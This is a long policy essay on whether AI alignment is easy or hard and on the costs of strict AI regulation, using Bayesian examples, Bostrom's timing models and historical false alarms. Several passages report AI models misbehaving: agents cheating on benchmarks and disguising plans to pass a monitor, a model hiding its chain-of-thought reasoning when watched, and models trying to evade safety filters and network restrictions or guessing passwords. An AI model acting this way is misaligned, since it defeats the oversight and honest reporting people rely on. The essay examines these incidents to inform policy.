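A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most had resubmitted the same model to get a luckier score, but some had imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

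A legislator should be impressed by how cheap this research has become. An agent's time cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher's. If alignment is moderately hard, a great deal of cheap research could solve it. But the study is limited as evidence that alignment is easy, because all ten faults were ones that people already knew about and could measure. That made it safe to leave them to the agents, but agents could probably fix such faults whether alignment is easy or hard. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks, and they say that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to check.

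### Why good behaviour may not last

Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all expect supervision to become much harder once models are clearly superhuman. Two recent developments suggest it may already be getting harder.

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported that this awareness was elevated, though lower than in some other recent models. The company tried to make its tests realistic by using real software projects and records of real sessions, and thought it unlikely that the model's awareness had seriously distorted the results. In its August report, however, the company accepts that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

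Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and developers check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model it began releasing in September 2026, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it. Earlier models struggled to solve a problem without writing out their reasoning. Astra can fill its written reasoning with something irrelevant, such as a promise to picture a calm scene, and still give the right answer. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, says in Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* that Astra does this most when it detects that somebody is watching.

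Reassuringly, OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, and it has seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. So the new model seems to behave better, but people have less opportunity to find out why.

OpenAI is also trying a method called "confessions", in which a model earns one reward for completing a task and another for telling the truth about how it did so. In tests the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful, even when the model had broken the rules. This is encouraging, but researchers can confirm a confession only if they have another way of knowing what happened, so the method will be hardest to check in the cases where people most need it.

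Hubinger uses model organisms and values them for trying things out, but he remains much more worried than Garriga-Alonso. In September, after a colleague at Anthropic resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Dalrymple is a well-known optimist and Hubinger a well-known pessimist, but their estimates may be close enough to support the same policies. In the earlier worked example, light policy leads to catastrophe in 60% of hard worlds. Dalrymple's 5–8% then corresponds to an 8–13% chance of the hard world, and a figure of 10% from Hubinger would correspond to about 17%. Both are above the 6.7% at which the policy costing 2 became worthwhile and far below the 67% required for the one costing 20, so both would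 justify some precautions but not the most expensive ones. This conversion is as rough as the earlier one, and Hubinger's figure covers only ten years.

Others think alignment is possible but doubt that companies will achieve it on their own. Russell said in December 2025 that AI systems would have to become millions of times safer to match the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors. On that view, even strong evidence that a solution exists would not show that anyone will use it.

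### When test scores improved but the risk rating got worse

Companies publish a "system card" with each new model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. In its cards, Anthropic also rates the risk of serious harm from misaligned models. When it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in the spring. It also called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far, based on an automated audit for bad behaviour.

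By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the rating at "low rather than very low". It was still "low" when Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best audit scores of any model so far.

The rating and the scores moved in opposite directions because Anthropic had become less certain about the risk. It attributed the change to the summer's incidents. The July card had come out the day after Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own incidents. The company had learned that models could do well in its audits and still do things it hadn't expected.

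A legislator should therefore pay more attention to the new rating than to the new scores, but shouldn't read too much into either. The words "very low" and "low" don't show whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. Anthropic also bases the rating partly on the claims that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that its safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm. So the risk could rise because a model became more capable or a safeguard proved weaker, even if alignment was no harder than before.

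### Crash tests without seat belts

The commentator Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, thinks people have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from AI incidents. He argues that in most of the more worrying ones, the companies had taken away the protections that ordinary users have. He compares this to engineers removing a car's seat belts, airbags and automatic brakes, seeing the crash-test dummies come off badly, and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. He accepts that there are reasons for concern but thinks some of the coverage has been too alarmist.

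Several facts support him. OpenAI's models became far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the public version's software and instructions. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and Claude Mythos wrote in its reasoning that it was "fairly confident" the internet it was using was simulated. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target has made a mistake, but it hasn't necessarily shown that it is willing to hurt people.

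The best reply is that alignment is supposed to make a model behave well even when nothing forces it to, so testing a model without safeguards is closer to testing the driver than the seat belts. A seat belt also works whatever the driver wants, whereas a model may learn to get around a monitor, as Astra can when told to. If safeguards become less reliable as models improve, how models would behave without them matters more.

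Hanania's analogy is also less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the agents knew what they were doing, according to Hindustan Times. Misbehaviour also isn't limited to tests with the safeguards off. While using Opus 5 for its own work, Anthropic caught it occasionally trying to get past safety filters or network restrictions. An early version that had accidentally been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. But at a million responses a day, that rate could still mean up to a hundred attempts.

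These incidents are somewhat more likely in the hard world than in the benign one, but they could easily happen in either. OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face partly because they had cheated during training without anyone catching them, a familiar problem that better training might fix. The Anthropic incidents are weaker evidence that alignment is hard, since the models had been misinformed about where they were.

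Hanania also argues that the dangers of new technologies, apart from medical ones, usually show up quickly. Cars, railways and aeroplanes, for example, killed people from the start. This is a reasonable point about the AI we have now, but Hubinger is worried about systems that nobody has built yet. Today's AI can't yet do what he fears, so there would probably have been no catastrophe so far whether alignment is easy or hard.

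### How much good behaviour should change an estimate

Suppose a legislator thinks that the benign world and the hard world are equally likely. A company then releases a model that does well in an alignment audit. The legislator thinks there was a 95% chance of this in the benign world and an 85% chance in the hard one, since developers in both worlds train their models until they pass. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the hard world:

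(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 47%

The good result reduced the estimate by only three percentage points. A bad result would have moved the estimate much further, up to 75%, because it has a 15% chance in the hard world but only a 5% chance in the benign one.

| Result | Chance in the benign world | Chance in the hard world | New probability of the hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good audit | 95% | 85% | 47% |
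| Good audit, when models often recognise tests | 95% | 94% | just under 50% |
| Bad audit | 5% | 15% | 75% |
| Pass on a more revealing test | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Fail on a more revealing test | 40% | 90% | 69% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a pessimist can fairly give more weight to one failure than to one success. Successes must still count as some evidence, because anyone who would have become more worried after a bad audit has to become at least slightly less worried after a good one.

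A good audit result is weaker evidence of alignment when models are better at hiding misalignment. In the second row, models in the hard world often recognise the audit and behave well during it, so a good result is nearly as likely there as in the benign world. This is why the news about Astra's reasoning matters even though the model behaved better than its predecessor. If people can't tell whether a model is behaving well for the right reasons, its good behaviour should reassure them less.

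In a long run of good audits, each pass after the first few adds very little evidence that alignment is easier, because the results aren't independent. If one model can pass while hiding its faults, its successors probably can too. If the results were independent, ten models passing in a row would lower the probability of the hard world from 50% to about 25%.

The last two rows describe a test that a model would probably fail in the hard world. A pass reduces the estimate to 14%, which is still high enough to support the policy costing 2. A failure raises it to 69%, just enough to support even the policy costing 20. An ordinary good audit wouldn't change the legislator's vote on either policy. A government that wants to learn which world it is in should therefore spend its money on tests that could show the optimists are wrong, even though companies have the least reason to run them.

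### Observations that would separate the two worlds

Chen and colleagues suggest a test: using what researchers know about one generation of models to forecast how the next will misbehave. If the forecasts are usually right, developers probably understand what they are building. Fixing one generation's faults is much less reassuring if the next goes wrong in a way that nobody expected. Researchers would have to publish the forecasts before training the new model, because almost any fault looks predictable afterwards.

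Another good sign would be alignment that lasts through further training. Developers could fix a fault, train the model for a long time on unrelated work such as programming, and then test whether the fix still holds. It would be especially encouraging if the fix held in tasks lasting several days. Chen and colleagues worry that such tasks will be slow to study, so alignment may improve more slowly than models' abilities, for which developers get quicker feedback. A growing delay between finding faults and fixing them would suggest that they were right.

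One team could train some models to hide a dangerous tendency, mix them with ordinary ones and give them all to a second team to audit, without saying whether any were faulty. If the second team reliably identified the faulty models, even when those models were trying to pass, a clean audit of a new model would be much better evidence of safety than it is now. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise as models improved, since auditors who can find faults in Opus 5 may miss them in its successors.

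Researchers can also compare how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Similar rates of misbehaviour would suggest that it doesn't behave better just because it is being tested. If it often tried to get around restrictions in ordinary use but hardly ever in tests, the tests would be nearly useless. The comparison requires good monitoring of ordinary use, so it will become harder if more models can hide their reasoning as Astra can.

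The hardest thing to learn is whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested AI agents on a version of this problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. Researchers could extend the experiment by using questions that they can answer but the weaker model can't, and steadily increasing the difference in ability between the two models. If alignment is easy, the stronger model should stay honest as the difference grows. If it starts to exploit its supervisor's ignorance when the difference is large enough, that would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, even if every model on the market still seemed to behave well.

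## What strict policy costs if the danger was small

If it turns out that alignment was easy and AI companies were careful enough, a government that chose strict policy will have slowed AI down for nothing. The third premise of the robustness argument is that this loss would be small and recoverable. In the worked example, a legislator who gave the hard world a 40% chance would vote for a policy with a loss of 2 and against one with a loss of 20, so the decision depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

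### How many lives a delay could cost

The most serious loss might be the people who die before AI can save them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if nobody operates. He thinks this comparison is better than the common one with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

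His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, since 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

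(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%.

The limit is so high because the gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

Congress is not choosing between now and never, so a legislator also needs to know what each year of delay would cost. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year. A one-year delay would cost that many lives only if superintelligence would prevent every death, including those from accidents, murder and war. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the figure is about 6 million. In the worked example, where a loss of 100 meant the death of everyone alive, a policy costing 2 was as bad as about 160 million deaths. How long a delay would have to be to cost that many lives depends on what AI could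 do:

| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Delay that would cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 26 years |
| 1% | 620,000 | 260 years |

Bostrom expects medical advances from AI systems just short of AGI to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. But if a slowdown pushes every later treatment back by a year, a year's worth of patients will still miss out on each one, even if that happens in 2050 rather than 2030.

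Which row is realistic depends on why the world is benign. If AI would only ever have produced a few useful drugs, the last row may be too generous. The first row describes an AI that has practically abolished death, and an AI that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if it were misaligned. So people who expect the most from AI also have the most to lose, whether policy is too strict or too lax.

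In the middle row, a one-year delay loses less than 0.1 on the worked example's scale. If that delay still cut the risk of catastrophe in the hard world by 30 points, strict policy would be worthwhile even if the hard world had a less than 1% probability. A one-year delay would probably reduce the risk by much less than that.

### How long to wait for safer AI

In a second calculation, Bostrom works out when the extra safety from waiting stops being worth the deaths. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, and that one person in 40 dies each year until the launch. Waiting longer is then worthwhile, roughly, as long as

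yearly fall in the launch risk > yearly risk of death × chance that the launch succeeds

Suppose the launch risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. The first year's research removes two percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait also costs two points. Because the gain and the loss are almost equal, the best wait is only eight months. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

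| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes sense if research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, a 50% risk falls by half a percentage point in the first year. The deaths during that year outweigh a reduction of even a full point, so there is no reason to wait. If research removes 90% a year, a 20% risk falls to 2% within a year, and the remaining risk is too small to justify waiting much longer. The longest waits are justified when the risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

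If the initial risk is only 1%, the best delay is zero at all four rates in the table. So if the danger was always small, any delay a government enforces is a loss.

However, the calculation exaggerates that loss, because far fewer than one person in 40 dies each year. With 170,000 deaths a day among about 8 billion people, the rate is under 0.8%. The average person has 40 years left, but most people's risk of dying is low now and will rise as they age. At a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for people ageing during the wait, the same formula gives a wait of more than eight years instead of eight months.

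Other assumptions matter just as much. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic version is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice becomes waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it goes back to launching immediately. If people care less about each extra year the more years they already have, they should wait 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to rely too much on the exact numbers, which is sensible because reasonable changes to the assumptions can move the answer by decades.

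### Whose lives count

The calculation covers only people alive now. Bostrom says so and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI, calls this very uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He also objects that the calculation ignores the preferences most people have about the world after their death.

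Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the best wait before launch. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reprogrammed its basic model, supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, their best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. They could still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of nearly 19%. Every wait in the table rose by at least four years. The reader calls the method crude, but it shows how little of their own life expectancy a selfish person would have to give up to make later generations safer, if the promised lifespans are real.

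The simple formula also justifies some launches that would kill most people. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. Suppose superintelligence killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, and the launch would count as worthwhile under the formula. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a higher average clearly isn't enough to justify a launch. A 97% chance of killing everybody is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom doesn't recommend either gamble. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and later versions of his model assume that people are more averse to risk.

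Haggstrom adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Consent is a problem for strict policy too, because patients whom superintelligence might have saved haven't agreed to the delay.

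Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, while young and healthy people are better able to wait. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay. The forum post *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observes that Western politicians tend to be old, which may give them a personal reason to hurry.

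Most of these objections are reasons not to risk everyone's life, but that risk is very small if alignment is easy and AI organisations are competent. In that case, even someone who cares deeply about future generations should regret a delay, because it lets people die without making anyone safer. The objections are therefore good reasons not to rush ahead without knowing whether alignment is hard, but they don't show that strict policy would do little harm if alignment turned out to be easy.

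Delaying superintelligence would cause fewer deaths if its medical benefits were smaller than assumed. It might not defeat ageing, or only rich people might be able to afford the treatments. Bostrom admits that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. People might also get longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if the world became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people could expect to live that long. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. If narrower AI systems could produce it, a law that restricted only the most general systems would cause far fewer deaths than the first row of the deaths table suggests.

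### Why the timing of a pause matters

Bostrom supports some pauses. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly until they have AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. Researchers today have to guess what the dangerous systems will look like, but once one exists they can study it directly, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up safety research.

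To estimate how long such a pause should last, he assumes that safety research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months after AGI arrives, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. At those rates, the risk nearly halves in 16 months. If AGI is five years away, the best pause is about nine months when the initial risk is 20% and about 16 months when it is 50%. If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, it would often be best for them to reach it sooner than they otherwise would.

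A year's delay causes roughly the same number of deaths whenever it happens, so a legislator should pause late if that would make AI much safer than pausing early. But Bostrom assumed, without measuring it, a burst of safety progress once researchers could study the first AGI. If that AGI could deceive them, having it to study might help less than he expects.

A late pause also requires somebody to stop when the system is most valuable and rivals are close behind. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead at present and that any lead is only a few months long. That is too short for a 16-month pause, so one or more governments would probably have to enforce it.

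He also models a developer that tests its system repeatedly and launches only when the results are good enough. This works better than choosing a date in advance, because a safe system can launch early and a dangerous one can be held back. It would reduce the losses from strict policy if the danger was small, provided that whoever decides is willing to act on good results as well as bad ones.

### Economic growth and other dangers

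Delay would also cost money, but economists have found reasons not to accept much risk for the sake of growth alone. A 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, examines how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. The society should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

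In a simplified example, suppose life at today's income is worth 100, and unlimited wealth could raise it to only 110 because more wealth adds little once people have most of what they want. Accepting a risk of extinction for that wealth makes sense only if the risk is below 9%. If AI also doubled the length of life, the value would be 220 and the limit would be 55%. So a legislator assessing the harm from a slowdown should worry less about lost growth than about lost years of life, at least in a country that is already rich.

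Other economists suggest that slow growth can itself be dangerous. In a 2020 model that Bostrom also describes, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that humanity can build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might increase the danger in the short run but get humanity through this period sooner.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching superintelligence too early against the other threats it might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

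The best time to launch depends on how large the other dangers are. Suppose the launch risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year. If the other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting about 16 years gives humanity the best odds of survival. If that chance is 0.5%, the best wait is 11 months. On Bostrom's calculation, which counts only the lifespans of people alive now, launching immediately would be best in both cases.

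The essay *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* also concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats, and to increase it if not. In the benign world, where AI is not dangerous, a ten-year delay would add almost one percentage point to the chance of extinction if other threats carry a 0.1% chance each year. That is about half the loss from the less harmful policy in the worked example, not counting deaths from ordinary disease.

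### Fewer developers and shared weaknesses

Strict policies that restrict who may build powerful AI have a drawback even if they don't slow development. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that licences and similar limits would leave a few companies in control of the market and expose many products to the same flaw. They expect this to make society less able to cope with shocks. For example, if a company has relied on keeping its model secret and somebody leaks it, there may be no other defence ready.

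They also expect the restrictions to weaken defenders. Google has added language models to a tool that finds bugs by feeding software unusual inputs, which helps maintainers fix flaws before attackers find them. If a law or a safety filter makes models useless for this work, maintainers lose that help, but a determined attacker can train their own model. If only a few companies were licensed, few researchers would have the access they need to study the safety of the most capable models.

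Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack shows that powerful models can also aid attacks, including ones nobody intended. Defenders therefore still need good tools, but wider access to such models favours them only if they can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that if alignment is hard, having few developers is an advantage, because inspectors can watch five companies much more closely than 500. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on who may build AI are appealing, and possibly necessary, if the danger is superintelligence. They don't believe a compromise would solve the problem, because spreading AI widely helps against ordinary misuse but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

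A calculation shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose each AI model has a 5% chance of a serious failure, independently of the others. If society relies equally on ten models, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only a tenth of the products that use AI. If society relies on one model, the chance of a failure is 5%, but a failure affects all of those products. The average damage is the same in both cases. People who think society can recover from a partial failure should prefer ten models, and those who think a single failure could kill everyone should prefer one.

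If alignment is easy and AI organisations are competent, concentrating AI development in a few companies makes failures rarer but much larger. How much a law would concentrate development depends on what the law restricts. Requiring a licence for only the very largest training runs would exclude few competitors, since hardly anyone else can afford such runs. A ban on releasing any capable model for download would affect universities, small companies and the people who maintain free software.

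### What enforcement would involve

Even a narrow rule may become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. It would take about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten. Inspectors who once visited a few very large data centres would have to search ordinary offices. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns of "increasingly draconian measures" for this reason.

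The halving rate is invented, but the pattern means that doubling the length of a policy can more than double the enforcement it needs. A one-year pause might require little more than checking that a few companies' largest data centres are idle. A ban lasting decades might require governments to track every advanced chip and monitor research, which Bostrom worries could make society more totalitarian. If that happened and the danger was small, the rules would have done lasting harm without being needed.

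Some rules are instead too weak to protect anyone. Bostrom describes "safety theater", in which companies spend their time on paperwork and useful applications arrive late, but the risks stay the same. A government might also exempt its own security agencies. Development would then move from companies into military programmes, which are more secretive and may be less skilled at alignment. He thinks this could also make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power.

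A pause may also last longer than anyone intended. Each time the date for lifting it arrives, officials may decide to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He suggests that it could happen even if each official is perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group can wait for decades, although many of the people they govern cannot. Competition between developers would normally end such a delay, but an effective worldwide ban would remove that competition.

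### Development that moves elsewhere

If one country adopts a strict policy alone, AI development may continue in another country or in secret. Bostrom worries that development would shift towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. The restrictive country would lose jobs, tax revenue and influence over how companies build AI, and would still be affected by whatever others built.

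Strict policy could make a benign world dangerous, since a world is benign only if the organisations building AI take ordinary care. Suppose alignment is so easy that careful developers in one country run no risk of catastrophe, while careless developers in another run a 10% risk. If the careless country has a 20% chance of building superintelligence first, the total risk is 2%. If a strict law slows the careful country so much that this chance rises to 50%, the total risk is 5%. The harm from those three extra percentage points of risk outweighs the whole cost of the cheaper policy in the worked example.

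Nobody knows how much AI development would move abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by lowering their safety standards, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never caused an arms race. This argument is good for hospital software or self-driving cars but much weaker for superintelligence, whose failures would not stop at a border. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also leaves out military AI.

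An international agreement would leave developers fewer places to move to, but Bostrom thinks it would also make a permanent ban more likely, because AI development could not continue anywhere outside the agreement. A loose agreement would leave AI development to the states that refused to join or cheated. He suggests a more limited arrangement in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. Some risk of cheating would remain, but less of the world would depend on two governments ending the pause.

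### Which losses people could recover

Some of the losses from strict policy are permanent but limited, while others have no obvious limit, so the worst come first in this ranking:

| Loss | Could people recover it? | What would make it larger |
|---|---|---|
| A war or lasting dictatorship that the policy causes | Probably not | Intrusive enforcement, accusations of cheating |
| A pause that never ends | Only if a later government ends it | No end date, no competitors outside it |
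| Deaths that AI would have prevented | No | A long delay, very capable AI |
| Development that moves to another country | Partly, over many years | A strict law in one country alone |
| A concentrated market and weaker defences | Partly, once new developers enter | Limits that cover small developers |
| Late products, lost profits and paperwork | Mostly | Slow or badly designed approval |

Deaths come third, even though they are irreversible, because their number depends on how long the delay lasts. A one-year pause would lead to at most one year's worth of deaths that AI would have prevented. A permanent pause would add the preventable deaths of every later year, and would also deprive future generations of any other benefits AI might have brought them.

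The ranking would change if AI were less capable. If it could prevent only a few deaths, even a long delay would do relatively little harm, and a concentrated market might do more. Bad enforcement would stay near the top, because a government can abuse the power to inspect and shut down data centres whether or not AI can cure diseases.

The history of nuclear power is a warning about the losses strict policy can cause. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people generally believe that a public backlash in many countries severely limited what nuclear power could achieve. A country can repeal a rule quickly, but it may take many years to train engineers again, rebuild an industry and persuade investors that the rule won't return.

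Delayed products and lost profits are the easiest losses to recover from. If a regulator takes six months to approve a better translation program, people use the old one in the meantime. A small company may go bankrupt while it waits for a licence, but another can usually take its place once the rules are loosened.

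## False alarms and complacency

A needless slowdown wastes money and leads to avoidable deaths while it lasts, and afterwards people may be less willing to believe anyone who warns them about AI. Complacency can also outlast the decision that caused it, because a risk looks smaller each time people take it and escape harm. A legislator who has to err in one direction should know how common each mistake is and how long people take to notice it.

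### How often precautions prove needless

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tested a frequent complaint by critics of regulation that governments act against dangers that don't exist. They gathered 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction and checked each against the scientific evidence. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that a government had taken action and that scientists later had high confidence (at least 67%) that the suspected danger wasn't real.

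| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

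One in 22 isn't a reliable estimate of the share of precautions that are needless, because the sample includes only cases that somebody had complained about, and a third of them were still unsettled. Among the 64 cases classed as real, unsettled or false, false alarms would make up 6% if every unsettled case turned out to be a real danger, and 56% if every one turned out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count better supports the narrower claim that people allege false alarms far more often than they can prove them.

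The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu. It resembled the strain of 1918, which had killed 40–50 million people. Many of President Ford's scientific advisers thought the vaccine was safe and there was little to lose, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. According to the minutes, his committee never really discussed the idea.

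About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The expected epidemic did not occur. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and dealing with them probably cost about as much as the vaccination programme.

Ford's decision was still defensible. A flu pandemic in 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans, partly because most of the vaccine arrived too late. But the assumption that there was "little to lose" was wrong, and it is also the third premise of the robustness argument.

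Everybody could see within a year that swine flu had not returned, but another of the four false alarms lasted much longer. American regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, in the late 1960s, after animal studies suggested that irradiated food might be harmful. They did not start again until the 1980s, and shoppers' reluctance has kept the method rare ever since. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch overregulation quickly, but food irradiation fits that claim poorly. A needless AI slowdown could last just as long, because no event like the end of a flu season would show that the danger had passed.

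### Germany's nuclear exit

The count of four also leaves out precautions that address real dangers but do more harm than they prevent. The list of false alarms excludes nuclear power because reactor accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers. But a government that closes reactors has to get electricity from another source, which may do more harm.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate the effects. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the missing electricity. The estimated cost to society was €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version under the same title (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) put it at about $12 billion, so the exact figure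 is uncertain. In both versions, the closures did more harm than any plausible reduction in nuclear risk could justify.

If a serious accident cost €500 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years to be worth €3–8 billion a year.

The policy still had the support of 81% of German residents in a 2015 survey, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, and the shift to coal and imports persisted through 2019. Nobody can show that a particular person died because a reactor closed. The victims of an AI slowdown would be just as hard to identify, since they would have died of diseases that AI might have cured. A harmful precaution can therefore last for years without losing public support.

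### Whether people stop listening

In the small town of Carnation, Washington, a siren warns residents if the dam upstream fails. It has gone off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor used to drive to the evacuation site whenever it sounded, but he told a reporter that nobody else was coming, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

Psychologists call the loss of trust in warnings after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling them. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible.

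The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different rates over 1986–2004. Tornadoes killed 12–29% more people than otherwise expected where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical amount of variation between areas. They estimated that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so the weather service couldn't save lives by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes if this also led to more false alarms.

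Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a storm and asked what they had done when they heard the warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they didn't seem to know that false alarms were more common there. About 65% of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. People's perception of the false alarm rate did not affect what they did.

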